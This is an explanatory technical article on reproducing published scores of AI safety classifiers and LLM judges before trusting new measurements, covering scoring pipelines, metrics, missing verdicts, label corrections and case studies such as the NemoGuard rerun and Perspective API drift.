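# Reproducing baseline scores before trusting new safety-classifier measurements

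## What a safety classifier measures, and why its old scores are checked first

A safety classifier is a model that labels or scores text for harm. Some are guard models, which developers train only for this task. Others are moderation APIs, which companies host and customers query over the internet. An ordinary language model can also do this task when prompted to act as a judge, and evaluators then call it an LLM judge.

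Most people encounter a classifier as a filter, usually without noticing. It screens what a user sends to a chatbot, what the chatbot sends back, or both. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with NVIDIA and that included some of NVIDIA's own models, points out that checking the chatbot's output matters most when an innocent-looking request draws a harmful answer. Some filters work while the answer is still being generated. *PGuard* (2026) describes one that scores the text after every new token (a word or a fragment of one) and sends the risk score along with the text. Slower models cannot read everything, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that its slower reasoning model then examines, according to its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*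 (2025).

Evaluators use the same models for grading. To measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, they collect a large number of its answers and have a classifier label them, since reading them all by hand would take too long. In the test that QCRI's *LLaMA Guard 4* describes, the final score is the fraction of answers that the classifier labels safe. The classifier's mistakes therefore become errors in the measurement of the chatbot.

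### From a text to a verdict

When a user asks a harmless question with an alarming word in it, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, software inserts the question into a template before the classifier receives it. The template in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) contains a list of forbidden categories, an instruction to assess either the user or the chatbot, the conversation, and a required output format. For the later Llama Guard 4, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives a separate prompt for each side of the conversation. The prompt for assessing the user must leave out the chatbot's reply, while the prompt for assessing the reply must include both messages. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* also words the safety rule differently in the two cases.

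A tokenizer then cuts the filled template into tokens, which may be too many for the classifier to take in at once. Prompt Guard, a small detector of attacks on language models, takes in up to 512 tokens at a time, and Meta recommends splitting anything longer into segments.

From the tokens the model computes a logit, a raw number, for every entry in its vocabulary; the higher the logit, the more likely the model is to write that token next. *SEALGuard* (2025), which covers Southeast Asian languages, has 152,064 entries. Only the logits for the two labels matter for the verdict. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) turns them into a probability with the softmax function, restricted to those two labels:

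$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{safe}}}}$$

If the frozen-process question gets a logit of 1.2 for "unsafe" and 2.6 for "safe", the formula gives 0.20. That number is the score.

Other recipes give different scores from the same logits. *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up the probabilities of all the likely tokens that contain "Yes" or "No", so that spelling variants count too. Another recipe takes the probability of "unsafe" over the whole vocabulary. Suppose "unsafe" has a probability of 0.45, "safe" has 0.35, and all other tokens share 0.20. The score is 0.45 over the whole vocabulary and 0.56 over the two labels alone, so with a threshold of 0.5, the text counts as harmful only under the two-label recipe. Documentation does not always specify the recipe clearly enough to reproduce it. In *How to get the probability score from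 Llama-Guard*, ctdfuji quotes the model card's one-sentence description of the score and asks whether anyone has code for it.

The threshold turns the score into a verdict. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a filter for Bangla, uses a threshold of 0.43 in its research setting and 0.35 in a setting meant to catch more harm, so it refuses a prompt that scores 0.40 only in the second setting. A pipeline that has the model output its most likely token also has an implicit threshold, which is 0.5 when there are two labels.

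When a classifier answers in words, a parser has to convert the answer into a label. Artificial Analysis received compact JSON from some models, "harmful" or "unharmful" from others and yes/no scores from the rest, and reduced all of it to safe or unsafe. This conversion can change the results substantially. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two F1 scores (explained below) for the guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B on user requests, 76.46 under a strict mapping of its labels and 83.72 under a loose one. On chatbot responses, the strict mapping scores higher, at 81.27 against 79.06. Inan and colleagues got only malformed output from an untuned Llama 2 model and recorded its result as zero, which reflects the model's formatting rather than its judgement.

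The last step is calculating the benchmark total. Artificial Analysis gives its three datasets equal weight, although one of them supplies 5,083 of the 7,232 prompts. Liu and colleagues weight each benchmark by its number of examples. The two rules would produce different totals from the same verdicts.

A classifier score is always the score of a whole pipeline, which includes everything between the input text and the recorded verdict: the template, the tokenizer, the model's weights, the numerical precision, the software that runs the model, the threshold and the parser.

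### Label first or reasoning first

Guard models like Llama Guard output little more than a label, while other classifiers generate an argument before the label. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3-8B generated 3.1 tokens per text and took 29 milliseconds, while GuardReasoner-8B, a model of the same size, generated 285 tokens and took 792 milliseconds. GuardReasoner-8B also had a higher F1 on user requests, 81.0 against 68.8, though the two models also differ in their training.

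For reproducing an old score, whether a classifier writes its label before or after its reasoning matters more than how fast it runs. When the label comes first, its probability depends only on the input. Some models explain the label afterwards, but that explanation can't change the score. GuardReasoner writes about 270 tokens of reasoning before its label, and each token influences the next. One different word near the start, perhaps from a rounding difference in the arithmetic, can therefore lead to a different argument and a different verdict.

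### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose people have carefully labelled 1,000 prompts, and a classifier has produced these invented counts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| Harmless | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags (100 of 125, or 80%). Specificity is the share of harmless prompts that it passes (855 of 875, or 97.7%). Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful (100 of 120, or 83.3%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. *RePolicy* (2026) writes it in counts, as twice the correct flags divided by the sum of twice the correct flags, the false alarms and the misses. Here that is 200 / (200 + 20 + 25), or 0.82.

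The F1 formula leaves out the 855 harmless prompts that the classifier correctly passed, which can distort the score. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models as judges on R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 recorded agent sessions, 52.7% of them labeled "unsafe". A judge that always answers "unsafe" has a specificity of zero, yet its F1 of 0.690 is higher than that of five of the models, even though all five distinguish safe from unsafe sessions to some degree. On the prompts in the table above, the same strategy would score only 0.22, because harmful prompts are rarer there. An F1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows what share of the test set is harmful.

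### Repeating, reproducing, replicating

*Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. A team repeats a result when it obtains its own result again. An independent group reproduces the result if it uses the original team's materials, and replicates it if it uses materials it developed entirely by itself. ACM swapped the meanings of "reproduce" and "replicate" in 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains, so older papers may use them the other way round.

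An evaluator repeats a safety-classifier measurement by rerunning last month's program on last month's prompts. Someone who downloads a published guard model and tries to get the F1 score on its model card is reproducing a measurement. Replicating a finding takes more work, because another team writes its own prompts and code to see whether, for example, one guard model still misses more harm than another. Checking a baseline score, which is a score recorded earlier for a given classifier on given inputs, means repeating or reproducing the measurement. A finding could fail to replicate even if the baseline score matches exactly.

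### Why the old scores come first

Evaluators check old prompts first because they know what scores to expect. If a classifier flags 4% of prompts that nobody has scored before, evaluators can't tell from that figure alone whether the pipeline works or the template is missing a line.

Researchers in other fields also reproduce old scores first. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) reproduces a published baseline "before measuring anything new". It also reruns five published variants of an X-ray classifier. All five score below their published values, by 0.0016 to 0.0094, and the paper reports this offset without tuning the models to remove it. *The C-index illusion* (2026), on models that predict survival times, counts a difference of up to 0.01 as a strict match and up to 0.03 as an approximate one, and reports anything larger as a gap. Both studies had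 to retrain their models, which introduces random variation, so an evaluator who reruns a safety classifier with its original weights can expect a closer match.

Errors are most worrying when the results still look right. In *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026), every analysis script first checks that the counts for individual slides add up to the saved total, and stops if they don't. The check caught three errors, one of which would have given "a plausible but wrong result".

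Behind the practice lies an argument with five premises:

1. The baseline is a sound record.
2. The classifier now running is the one that produced it.
3. The same input gets the same score.
4. The pipeline answers correctly where the answer is known.
5. The classifier errs on the new inputs as it does on the old.

Therefore an evaluator may read the new score in the way they read the old one.

Wang and colleagues, following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, hold that validity is a property of a particular interpretation and use of a score. For example, it may be true that the classifier flagged 4% even if the conclusion that users are sending fewer harmful prompts is false.

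Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the table are from last year, when the classifier flagged 120 of them, or 12%. This year it flags 40 of 1,000 new prompts, or 4%. If all five premises hold, the evaluator can calculate the number of harmful prompts from the number of flags. At a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97.7%, about 22 harmful prompts among the 1,000 would produce about 18 correct flags and 22 false alarms, for a total of 40. The number of harmful prompts would therefore have fallen from 125 to about 22.

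The flag rate could also have fallen from 12% to 4% because the old score was wrong or because the classifier changed. Last year's script may have counted every text on which the classifier returned an error as a flag, when the true rate was already 4%. Or a provider may have replaced the model behind its API, or a colleague may have raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. In either case, rerunning the old prompts would no longer give 12%, but the rerun alone wouldn't show which had happened.

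The third premise can fail through something as dull as padding. The example code in Google's *shieldgemma-2b* processes one text and reads the logits at its last position. Imagine that the evaluator ran last year's prompts one at a time and this year's in batches, with software that fills up the shorter texts with blank tokens at the end. The same code now reads many scores off a blank, and a prompt's score depends on how long its neighbours are. (Random wobble in single scores would rarely do this much. Over 1,000 prompts, changes in the two directions mostly cancel.)

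A pipeline can also reproduce its old scores and still be wrong. Suppose an LLM judge explains its verdicts, and the parser flags any output that contains the word "unsafe", including "this is not unsafe". Last year's prompts drew long explanations that often included that phrase, while this year's draw short ones. Rerunning the old prompts gives 12% again, with the same verdict on every item. Only prompts whose correct verdicts were established without the classifier would expose the fault.

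The remaining cause lies in the new prompts themselves. For example, they might use slang that the classifier has hardly seen. If 125 of them are harmful, as last year, but the classifier catches only 20 and raises 20 false alarms, it again flags 40 prompts, and its sensitivity has dropped from 80% to 16%. It still flags exactly 12% of the old prompts, as it would if only 22 of the new ones were harmful.

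## What it takes to reproduce a baseline score

The argument first assumes that the baseline is a reliable record. Usually, only a single number is available, in a paper, model card or log file. The person who recorded it may have used a different template, lost some of the test items or misread their own table. A rerun on the old inputs therefore tests both that number and the evaluator's own pipeline, and an error in either could cause a mismatch.

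### Old inputs before new ones

Suppose an evaluator skips the rerun and scores the new prompts straight away. They expect to flag about 12% but get 4%, so they look for a bug. They find that the template lacks a category, and adding it brings the rate to 7%. They look again and fix a setting that cuts off long prompts, which brings the rate to 11%. Both repairs may be correct, but the evaluator stops looking because the rate is now believable, and would not have looked at all if the first result had been 11%. Any fault that raises the rate is still in the pipeline.

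An evaluator who reruns the old inputs can decide in advance to stop adjusting the pipeline once it reproduces the old score. If the pipeline then gives a rate of 4% on the new prompts, the cause must be something about those prompts. For example, they may be longer than the old ones, so that truncation matters for the first time.

Evaluators who skip the baseline rerun have a lot of room to adjust their results. For Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, the choice between strict and loose label mapping matters even more on single benchmarks than on average. In *REALGUARD*, Liu and colleagues report that the loose mapping raises the model's F1 from 68.54 to 82.67 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, but lowers it from 91.58 to 76.19 on AegisSafetyTest. Someone who picks the mapping after seeing the new result can therefore move it by about 15 points and defend either choice. Reproducing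 a published ToxicChat score of 68.5 first determines which mapping to use, because only the strict mapping gives that score.

### Changing one thing at a time

An item whose verdict differs between two runs on the same text is called a flip. Which items flip, and whether the scores behind them moved, usually narrows down the fault:

| Fault | Typical trace | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | All verdicts match, but the totals differ | Apply both formulas to the same saved verdicts |
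| Label version | All verdicts match, but some hits have become false alarms or the reverse | Compare the same verdicts with the old and the new label file |
| Parser | The raw outputs match, but the verdicts differ | Run both parsers on the same saved outputs |
| Threshold | The scores match, and only items between the two thresholds flip | Apply both thresholds to the same saved scores |
| Truncation | Only long texts change their score | Rerun the longest texts with a higher limit |
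| Template | Scores shift on texts of every length | Rerun a few items with the documented template |

The table starts at the end of the pipeline and works backward because that order takes the least work. The evaluator can check the metric, labels, parser and threshold using only saved files, and needs to rerun the classifier only to check truncation and the template.

After each test, the evaluator restores the old setting before changing the next one. Otherwise two faults can cancel out. For example, a template that lacks a category lowers many scores, and a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.5 brings the number of flags back up, so the total matches the baseline even though the classifier flags different texts.

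Reproducing a baseline score depends on what the first team saved. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge to count how often language models gave harmful answers. Their main label files contain prompt numbers and labels, but not the text of the prompts or answers, or a fingerprint of the model weights. Those files are enough to recompute the totals, but not to rerun the judge on the same answers.

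Reproducing a baseline score requires the original answers, because an evaluator who regenerates them is measuring the chatbot again along with the classifier. Latif and colleagues ran the same four models twice on the same 200 prompts, using the most predictable decoding setting each time, and at most one answer in 100 was identical in both runs. For one model, the judge found 20 unsafe outputs in the first run and 11 in the second, where each output was graded repeatedly and labelled by majority vote.

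The same files also show that the choice of metric alone can cause a mismatch. The judge labelled 262 of the starting model's 1,553 final answers unsafe, which is 16.87%. Latif and colleagues reported 16.65% because they calculated the unsafe share for each prompt and then averaged over the 200 prompts. A rerun that pooled the answers would miss the baseline by 0.2 percentage points even if every label were identical.

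Rerunning one benchmark may not expose a fault in the setup. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) tested GuardReasoner-8B with and without its written reasoning. On BeaverTails, a large set of chatbot responses with harm labels, F1 was 87.4 with reasoning and 86.4 without. On XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution, it was 93.5 with reasoning and 78.4 without. An evaluator who accidentally switched off the reasoning and reran only BeaverTails would see a one-point gap and might well accept it.

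### The NemoGuard rerun

NemoGuard is a guard model from NVIDIA, built on *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025). Hoover and colleagues wanted to compare it with their own guard model, so they first tried to reproduce NemoGuard's published scores. They report reproducing all but one. On the chatbot responses in WildGuardTest, a benchmark of about 1,700 exchanges, the published F1 is 77.5, but they measured 64.5.

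They then read the outputs. NemoGuard gives its verdicts in JSON, a text format with named fields, and some of its answers had a "User Safety" field but not the "Response Safety" field they needed.

NemoGuard does not score 77.5 when run the way Hoover and colleagues ran it, and the missing fields are a plausible reason. Whether they explain the whole gap depends on how many there were and how the scoring script treated them, and the paper reports neither. For a rough calculation, suppose the script counted a missing field as "safe", and NemoGuard would otherwise have flagged as many responses as were actually harmful. For F1 to fall from 77.5 to 64.5, about 29% of its flags would have to disappear. If only 5% disappeared, F1 would drop by about two points, and most of the gap would need another explanation.

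The prompt is one possible explanation. The version Hoover and colleagues print includes an instruction to rate both the user's message and the response, but its output format lists only "Response Safety" and "Safety Categories". The prompt also adds a "Policy Violations" category for custom rules. A model that had learned to write both ratings in a fixed layout could easily make errors with this prompt.

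Randomness is another possible cause of the gap. Hoover and colleagues ran this benchmark three times with different random seeds, and NemoGuard's F1 had a standard deviation of 7.71 points, roughly what runs of 57, 64.5 and 72 would produce. The standard deviation was 1.41 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.56 for GuardReasoner-8B. If 64.5 is the mean of the three runs, a t-test against 77.5 gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the gap could in principle be due to chance. But a classifier that varies this much on fixed inputs has a problem regardless of its average score.

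The model may also differ. Ghosh and colleagues trained one variant on safety data alone and another with additional data about keeping a chatbot on topic. The second variant scored the 77.5, and the first scored 75.7. Both scores are averages over three random seeds. If each seed meant a separate training run, any single model may not have scored exactly 77.5.

Hoover and colleagues also ran Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardTest and got 69.9, close to the 70.0 that Ghosh and colleagues had reported. The test items, the labels and the F1 formula are therefore unlikely to be the cause of the NemoGuard discrepancy, so the search can focus on what was specific to NemoGuard, mainly its prompt, parser, decoding settings and weights.

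None of this shows which side made the error. The original script may have skipped answers without a verdict, which would have inflated the model's score, or the new prompt may have caused the missing verdicts. Comparing saved outputs from both sides would probably settle the question in an afternoon.

A third paper, *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind *REALGUARD*), also lists the higher figure, 77.50, for this model on this benchmark, but the figure was almost certainly copied from *AEGIS2.0* and so isn't a second measurement. All four of *GuardReasoner*'s harmfulness scores for the model match those in *AEGIS2.0* to the last digit, and it has only dashes for the benchmarks that *AEGIS2.0* leaves out.

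The scores that Hoover and colleagues counted as reproduced also differ from published figures. On XSTest, they got 88.2, while Ghosh and colleagues report 86.2 for the variant that scored 77.5 on WildGuardTest. On the Aegis 2.0 test set, Hoover and colleagues got 80.6, and the nearest published figure is 86.6, for the variant without the extra data. They may have compared their results with other figures, such as those on a model card. If they used the figures above, they counted a six-point gap as a successful reproduction.

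### When the classifier returns no verdict

Any large run produces some items without a verdict because the connection drops, the judge returns a refusal, or the output lacks a field. How the script handles these items can change the score considerably.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, half of them harmful. A classifier catches 430 of the harmful items, misses 70 and wrongly flags 50 safe ones, which gives an F1 of 0.878. If 10% of the verdicts are missing, spread evenly over all items, the score depends on how the script handles them. F1 stays at 0.878 if the script leaves those items out, but falls to 0.847 if it counts them as harmful and to 0.830 if it counts them as safe.

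All three choices appear in published work. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu and colleagues found that commercial models rejected from about 25% of their requests (GPT-4) to 46% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). They counted the rejected items as harmful, or as refusals in the refusal-detection task. At such rates, the rule for missing verdicts accounts for a good part of the score.

Latif and colleagues did the opposite in one of their checks. Their script had the judge grade the same saved outputs five times and took the majority vote. It recorded failed calls as "safe", which they point out could make the models look safer than they are. Nobody saved the number of failed calls, so the size of the effect is unknown.

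Scattered failures would have done little damage there. If the judge rates an answer unsafe whenever a call succeeds, three of the five calls must fail before the majority vote is "safe". Failures that recur on the same text are a bigger worry, because five failed calls count as five votes for "safe", which looks like perfect agreement. The check reports unanimous votes on 98.67% of items, which would include any such cases. Judges do sometimes fail on particular texts. In a separate analysis in the same paper, one judge declined to score some text about chemical and biological weapons, and Latif and colleagues excluded the ungraded items in that analysis.

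A script can avoid the problem by giving missing verdicts a separate label and reporting their number next to the score. Anyone who reruns the test can then apply the baseline's rule for handling them.

### When the labels change

A baseline can also move while the classifier stays exactly the same. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu and colleagues took items on which their own model disagreed with the benchmark's labels and asked three people to label them again, with the model's verdict and explanation in view. They then recalculated the F1 scores for detecting harmful requests:

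| Classifier | Six benchmarks, original labels | Six benchmarks, corrected labels | OpenAI Moderation, original labels | OpenAI Moderation, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.47 | 69.37 | 79.69 | 77.66 |
| GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning | 78.00 | 81.28 | 76.78 | 77.78 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 81.09 | 89.92 | 72.00 | 83.36 |

Llama Guard 3 scores 7.7 points higher than GuardReasoner-8B on the OpenAI Moderation benchmark with the original labels, but 5.7 points lower with the corrected labels.

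Much of this follows from how they chose the items. The annotators re-examined only items where GuardReasoner disagreed with the old label. There are only two labels, so each change turns a GuardReasoner error into a correct answer, and its score can only go up. Llama Guard 3 gains on changed items where it had also disagreed with the old label and loses on those where it had agreed. Each correction may still be justified, and the three annotators agreed 93.8% of the time, but they had read GuardReasoner's explanations. Re-examining a random sample of all items would have been a fairer basis for comparing the classifiers.

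A score on corrected labels is a new baseline. An evaluator who uses corrected labels and compares the result with the old score will see a mismatch of up to nine points in these averages, even if the pipeline works correctly.

The same table seems to swap the benchmark scores of the 1B and 3B versions of GuardReasoner with corrected labels. The overall scores are averages weighted by benchmark size. The 1B model's six benchmark scores average 86.91, but its printed average is 83.80. The 3B model's scores average 83.80, but its printed average is 86.91. Someone who tried to reproduce the 1B model's printed ToxicChat score of 85.46 would therefore fail even with a flawless pipeline.

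### One classifier in four papers

Llama Guard 3 is such a common point of comparison that several teams have run it on the same benchmarks. These are its F1 scores for detecting harmful chatbot responses:

| Benchmark | Ghosh and colleagues | Liu and colleagues, *GuardReasoner* | Hoover and colleagues | Liu and colleagues, *REALGUARD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 70.0 | 70.8 | 69.9 | 70.7 |
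| HarmBench | – | 85.1 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| SafeRLHF | – | 44.4 | 45.8 | 44.9 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 87.7 | 88.8 | 90.4 |
| BeaverTails | – | 67.8 | 71.3 | 67.7 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 65.7 | – | 71.8 | – |

On WildGuardTest, the four figures are within a point of each other, which is good agreement for teams that wrote their own code and used slightly different items. *GuardReasoner* lists 1,768 responses for this benchmark and *REALGUARD* lists 1,725.

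The scores agree less closely on BeaverTails, where Hoover and colleagues report a score more than three points above those of the other two teams. Their Llama Guard 3 prompt includes the same added category for policy violations as their NemoGuard prompt. This gives the model another reason to flag a response, which could raise its score on a benchmark where it misses a lot of harm. Confirming this explanation would require a rerun without that category.

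The six-point gap on Aegis 2.0 is harder to explain. Hoover and colleagues score Llama Guard 3 higher than Ghosh and colleagues do, but NemoGuard lower, so a uniformly easier version of the test set can't explain the gap.

Llama Guard 3 therefore has no single published baseline on most of these benchmarks. A score of 68 on BeaverTails reproduces the results of two papers but not a third. Before the rerun, it makes sense to choose the paper whose template and item list are closest to one's own, because with three published scores it is easy to find a match afterwards.

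### Totals hide flips

Go back to the classifier with 430 hits, 70 misses and 50 false alarms, and suppose that on the rerun 30 of the old hits become misses while 30 of the old misses become hits. The counts are the same as before:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 430}{2 \times 430 + 50 + 70} = 0.878$$

Sensitivity and specificity are also the same, but 60 items got different verdicts in the two runs. Item-level agreement, the share of items with the same verdict in both runs, is 94% overall and only 88% among the harmful items.

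This matters when the flips have a pattern. If the classifier now misses 30 texts about self-harm that it used to catch, and catches 30 about fraud that it used to miss, it no longer measures the same thing. Its results will differ from the original's when the new inputs contain more self-harm than fraud.

Latif and colleagues report a real case, though from a mathematics test. One model solved 186 of 200 problems and a retrained version solved 176. The difference of 10 came from 22 problems on which the models disagreed, of which the first model solved 16 and the retrained version solved 6. On 15 of the 16 problems that only the first model solved, the retrained version gave no answer that the parser could read, which suggests that part of its deficit came from unfinished outputs rather than bad mathematics.

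Statistical tests for paired results don't replace the count of flips. Latif and colleagues use McNemar's test, which compares the number of items that changed in one direction, *b*, with the number that changed in the other, *c*. If changes in both directions are equally likely, the p-value is

$$p = \min\left\{1,\; 2\sum_{j=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{j}\, 2^{-(b+c)}\right\}$$

For 16 and 6 this gives 0.052. For 30 and 30 it gives 1, the least suspicious result possible, because the test detects only a net shift and the 60 flips balance out.

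### Why the margin of error is no excuse

Suppose the rerun catches 415 of the 500 harmful items instead of 430, so that sensitivity falls from 86% to 83%. The 95% confidence interval around the original 86% runs from about 83% to 89%, but this interval alone doesn't establish that the two results agree.

That interval describes how much the sensitivity might have differed if the first team had collected 500 other harmful texts. The rerun uses the same 500, so the choice of texts can't explain a difference between the runs. Something in the pipeline changed at least 15 verdicts.

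The formula for the variance of a paired difference makes the point exactly. If *a* and *b* are the old and new results on each of *n* items, the variance of the difference between their averages is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar b - \bar a) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(a) + \operatorname{Var}(b) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(a,b)\right]$$

When every item gets the same result in both runs, the covariance equals each of the two variances and the expression is zero. Sampling error therefore can't explain a difference in scores when a stable pipeline is rerun on identical items. The only legitimate source of variation is the pipeline's own randomness, which an evaluator can measure by running it several times.

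### How close is close enough

The right tolerance depends on what the two runs share. If they use the same weights, software, hardware and saved texts, and the classifier writes its label first, an evaluator can require the same verdict on every item and investigate each flip. Different hardware or software can shift scores slightly, so a few flips near the threshold are normal, and published flip rates are a guide to how many to expect. With a hosted service such as Google's Perspective API, a mismatch may also mean that the provider has changed the model.

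Classifiers that write out their reasoning need a wider tolerance for differences from published scores, but not as wide as one might expect. For *REALGUARD*, Liu and colleagues reran all three sizes of GuardReasoner on the benchmarks from the original GuardReasoner paper. No F1 score differed from the published one by more than 1.4 points, and the largest difference was on XSTest, which has only 446 responses.

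Scores on small benchmarks are more volatile because each item counts for more. With 430 hits, 70 misses and 50 false alarms, turning one hit into a miss lowers F1 by about 0.1 points on a scale of 100. With a tenth as many of each, the same change lowers it by 1.2 points. A tolerance of one point therefore allows several such changes on the large set but none on the small one, so it is better to state the tolerance as a number of items wherever item-level records exist.

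Deriving the tolerance from the spread of the rerun is also risky, because an unstable pipeline widens the tolerance. Two standard deviations is a common choice, and for NemoGuard on WildGuardTest that would be more than 15 points, so the score of 64.5 would count as a successful reproduction of 77.5. The evaluator should take the spread from a pipeline known to work or set a fixed upper limit on the tolerance.

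The planned measurement sets such a limit. If the evaluator hopes to detect a two-point change on new prompts, a baseline that matches to within three points is of little use. They should write the limit down before the rerun, for the same reason that they run the old inputs before the new ones.

Some mismatches remain unexplained despite every effort. Hoover and colleagues used their own score of 64.5 in their main comparison and gave the reported 77.5 in an appendix, which lets readers judge for themselves. An evaluator with an unexplained mismatch can still use the new score as a baseline for later runs of the same pipeline if the score is stable, but can't treat it as comparable with scores that other teams obtained in other ways.

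### Errors that both runs share

A matching score is evidence against faults that affect only one of the two runs, but not against faults they share. For example, a team that uses the original scoring script will also inherit any bugs in it. If the script records failed judge calls as "safe" and the judge fails on the same texts again, the team can reproduce the old score exactly, with the same error in it.

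A score can be reproduced even when the labels are wrong. *GuardReasoner* reported an average F1 of 81.09 for its 8B model on harmful requests, and the rerun in *REALGUARD* gave 80.98, both with the original labels. With the corrected labels, the same model scores 89.92. The agreement between the first two scores doesn't show which set of labels is more accurate.

Training data can also raise both scores. Ghosh and colleagues note that WildGuardTest and XSTest are close to the training data of the guard model WildGuard. WildGuard's F1 on WildGuardTest is reliably about 75. Hoover and colleagues report 74.2, and *REALGUARD* reports 75.6. WildGuard might do worse on unfamiliar kinds of responses, and rerunning WildGuardTest would not reveal that.

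## Whether it is still the same classifier

A rerun can reproduce every old score even after part of the pipeline has changed. For example, a lower length limit might cut off only the new, longer prompts. We therefore need separate evidence for the second premise, that the classifier now running is the one that produced the baseline.

### What has to stay the same

Two runs use the same classifier if they share the same weights, revision, template, precision, software and threshold. A revision is one saved state of a model's files. Developers sometimes replace a model's files without changing its name, so someone who downloads it by name alone gets whichever revision is current that day.

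A model with identical weights can score differently if its input changes. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained small safety classifiers and compared them with Ministral 3 8B, a general language model that they prompted to judge. They expected the judge's score in the main run to be within 0.5 points of its pilot score, but the difference was larger. In the pilot, the template and the tokenizer had each added a start-of-text marker, so the judge received two. With this kind of fault, they write, "the run completes and the numbers look plausible".

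Precision can also change without warning. Many graphics cards have a faster mode called TF32, which rounds numbers before multiplying them even if the program specifies full 32-bit precision. Alderete and colleagues turned it off and had their software read the setting back during each run.

A service's name doesn't specify these details either. OpenAI offers its moderation model under the alias "omni-moderation-latest", and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the model behind it may change. Guard models with public weights avoid that problem, but their users write or adapt the template, and few track its versions.

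### How the Perspective API changed

The Perspective API is the best-documented case of a classifier that changed but kept its name. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered this free service since 2017. It scores a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1, where toxicity roughly means rudeness that would drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. In 61 of them, researchers used it to score the output of language models or to screen the prompts used to test them.

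Many of these evaluations rely on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from web pages. RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective scores to choose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, then split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. Evaluators give the prompts to a language model and score its output with Perspective.

The published scores date from before September 2020. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, sent the same text to the API again:

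| | Published scores | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts (score above 0.5) | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average prompt score | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

By these counts, the number of toxic prompts fell by 46%. Pozzobon and colleagues give 49%, which is what one gets by rounding the new count down to 11,000. Hartmann and colleagues repeat the 49% figure.

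About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. The labels still matched for around 89% of prompts, because most were non-toxic both times. Only a little over half of the prompts originally labeled toxic kept that label.

Many of the new scores look like improvements. A sentence introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and a line about arthropods dropped from 0.84 to 0.11. Some prompts with obscene compound words, which the old version had missed, now scored high. But any change to the classifier, even an improvement, means that its new scores can't be compared directly with the baseline from earlier years.

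The change also affected HELM, a public benchmark that launched in November 2022 and covered 37 language models. HELM scored each model's outputs once, when it added the model, and kept the result. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs in April 2023, 13 models got a different toxic fraction (the share of outputs that Perspective flags), which caused 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its toxic fraction only fell from 0.107 to 0.090. The scores were so close that 17th and 34th place were just 0.018 apart after rescoring. Some models lost places because others moved past them, such as Microsoft's TNLGv2 7B, which fell two places although its score stayed at 0.096.

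Recently added models kept their scores, as expected if the API had changed in the meantime. The original ranking therefore disadvantaged some older models, because a harsher version of the classifier had graded them.

The change was even larger for UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic. Its main result was an expected maximum toxicity (the highest score among 25 outputs for a prompt, averaged over all prompts) of 33.2%. Only a couple of months after a conference accepted the paper, the same outputs scored 23.6%. If another team had tested a new method that spring and got 28%, it would have looked like progress over the published 33.2%, even though UDDIA did better under the same version of the API.

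UDDIA's comparison had a similar problem because it used scores for competing methods from an older paper. After Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to its competitors than in the published results.

They found no announcement that would explain such a large change. Jigsaw has a mailing list for updates, but has told users that it can't announce every one and that scores may change without notice.

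### Old prompt scores with new output scores

Evaluators who rescore every output can still make the subtler error of mixing classifier versions. Evaluators usually report RealToxicityPrompts results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and most teams use the published scores to divide the prompts. Those scores come from the old version of the classifier, while the new version scores the outputs.

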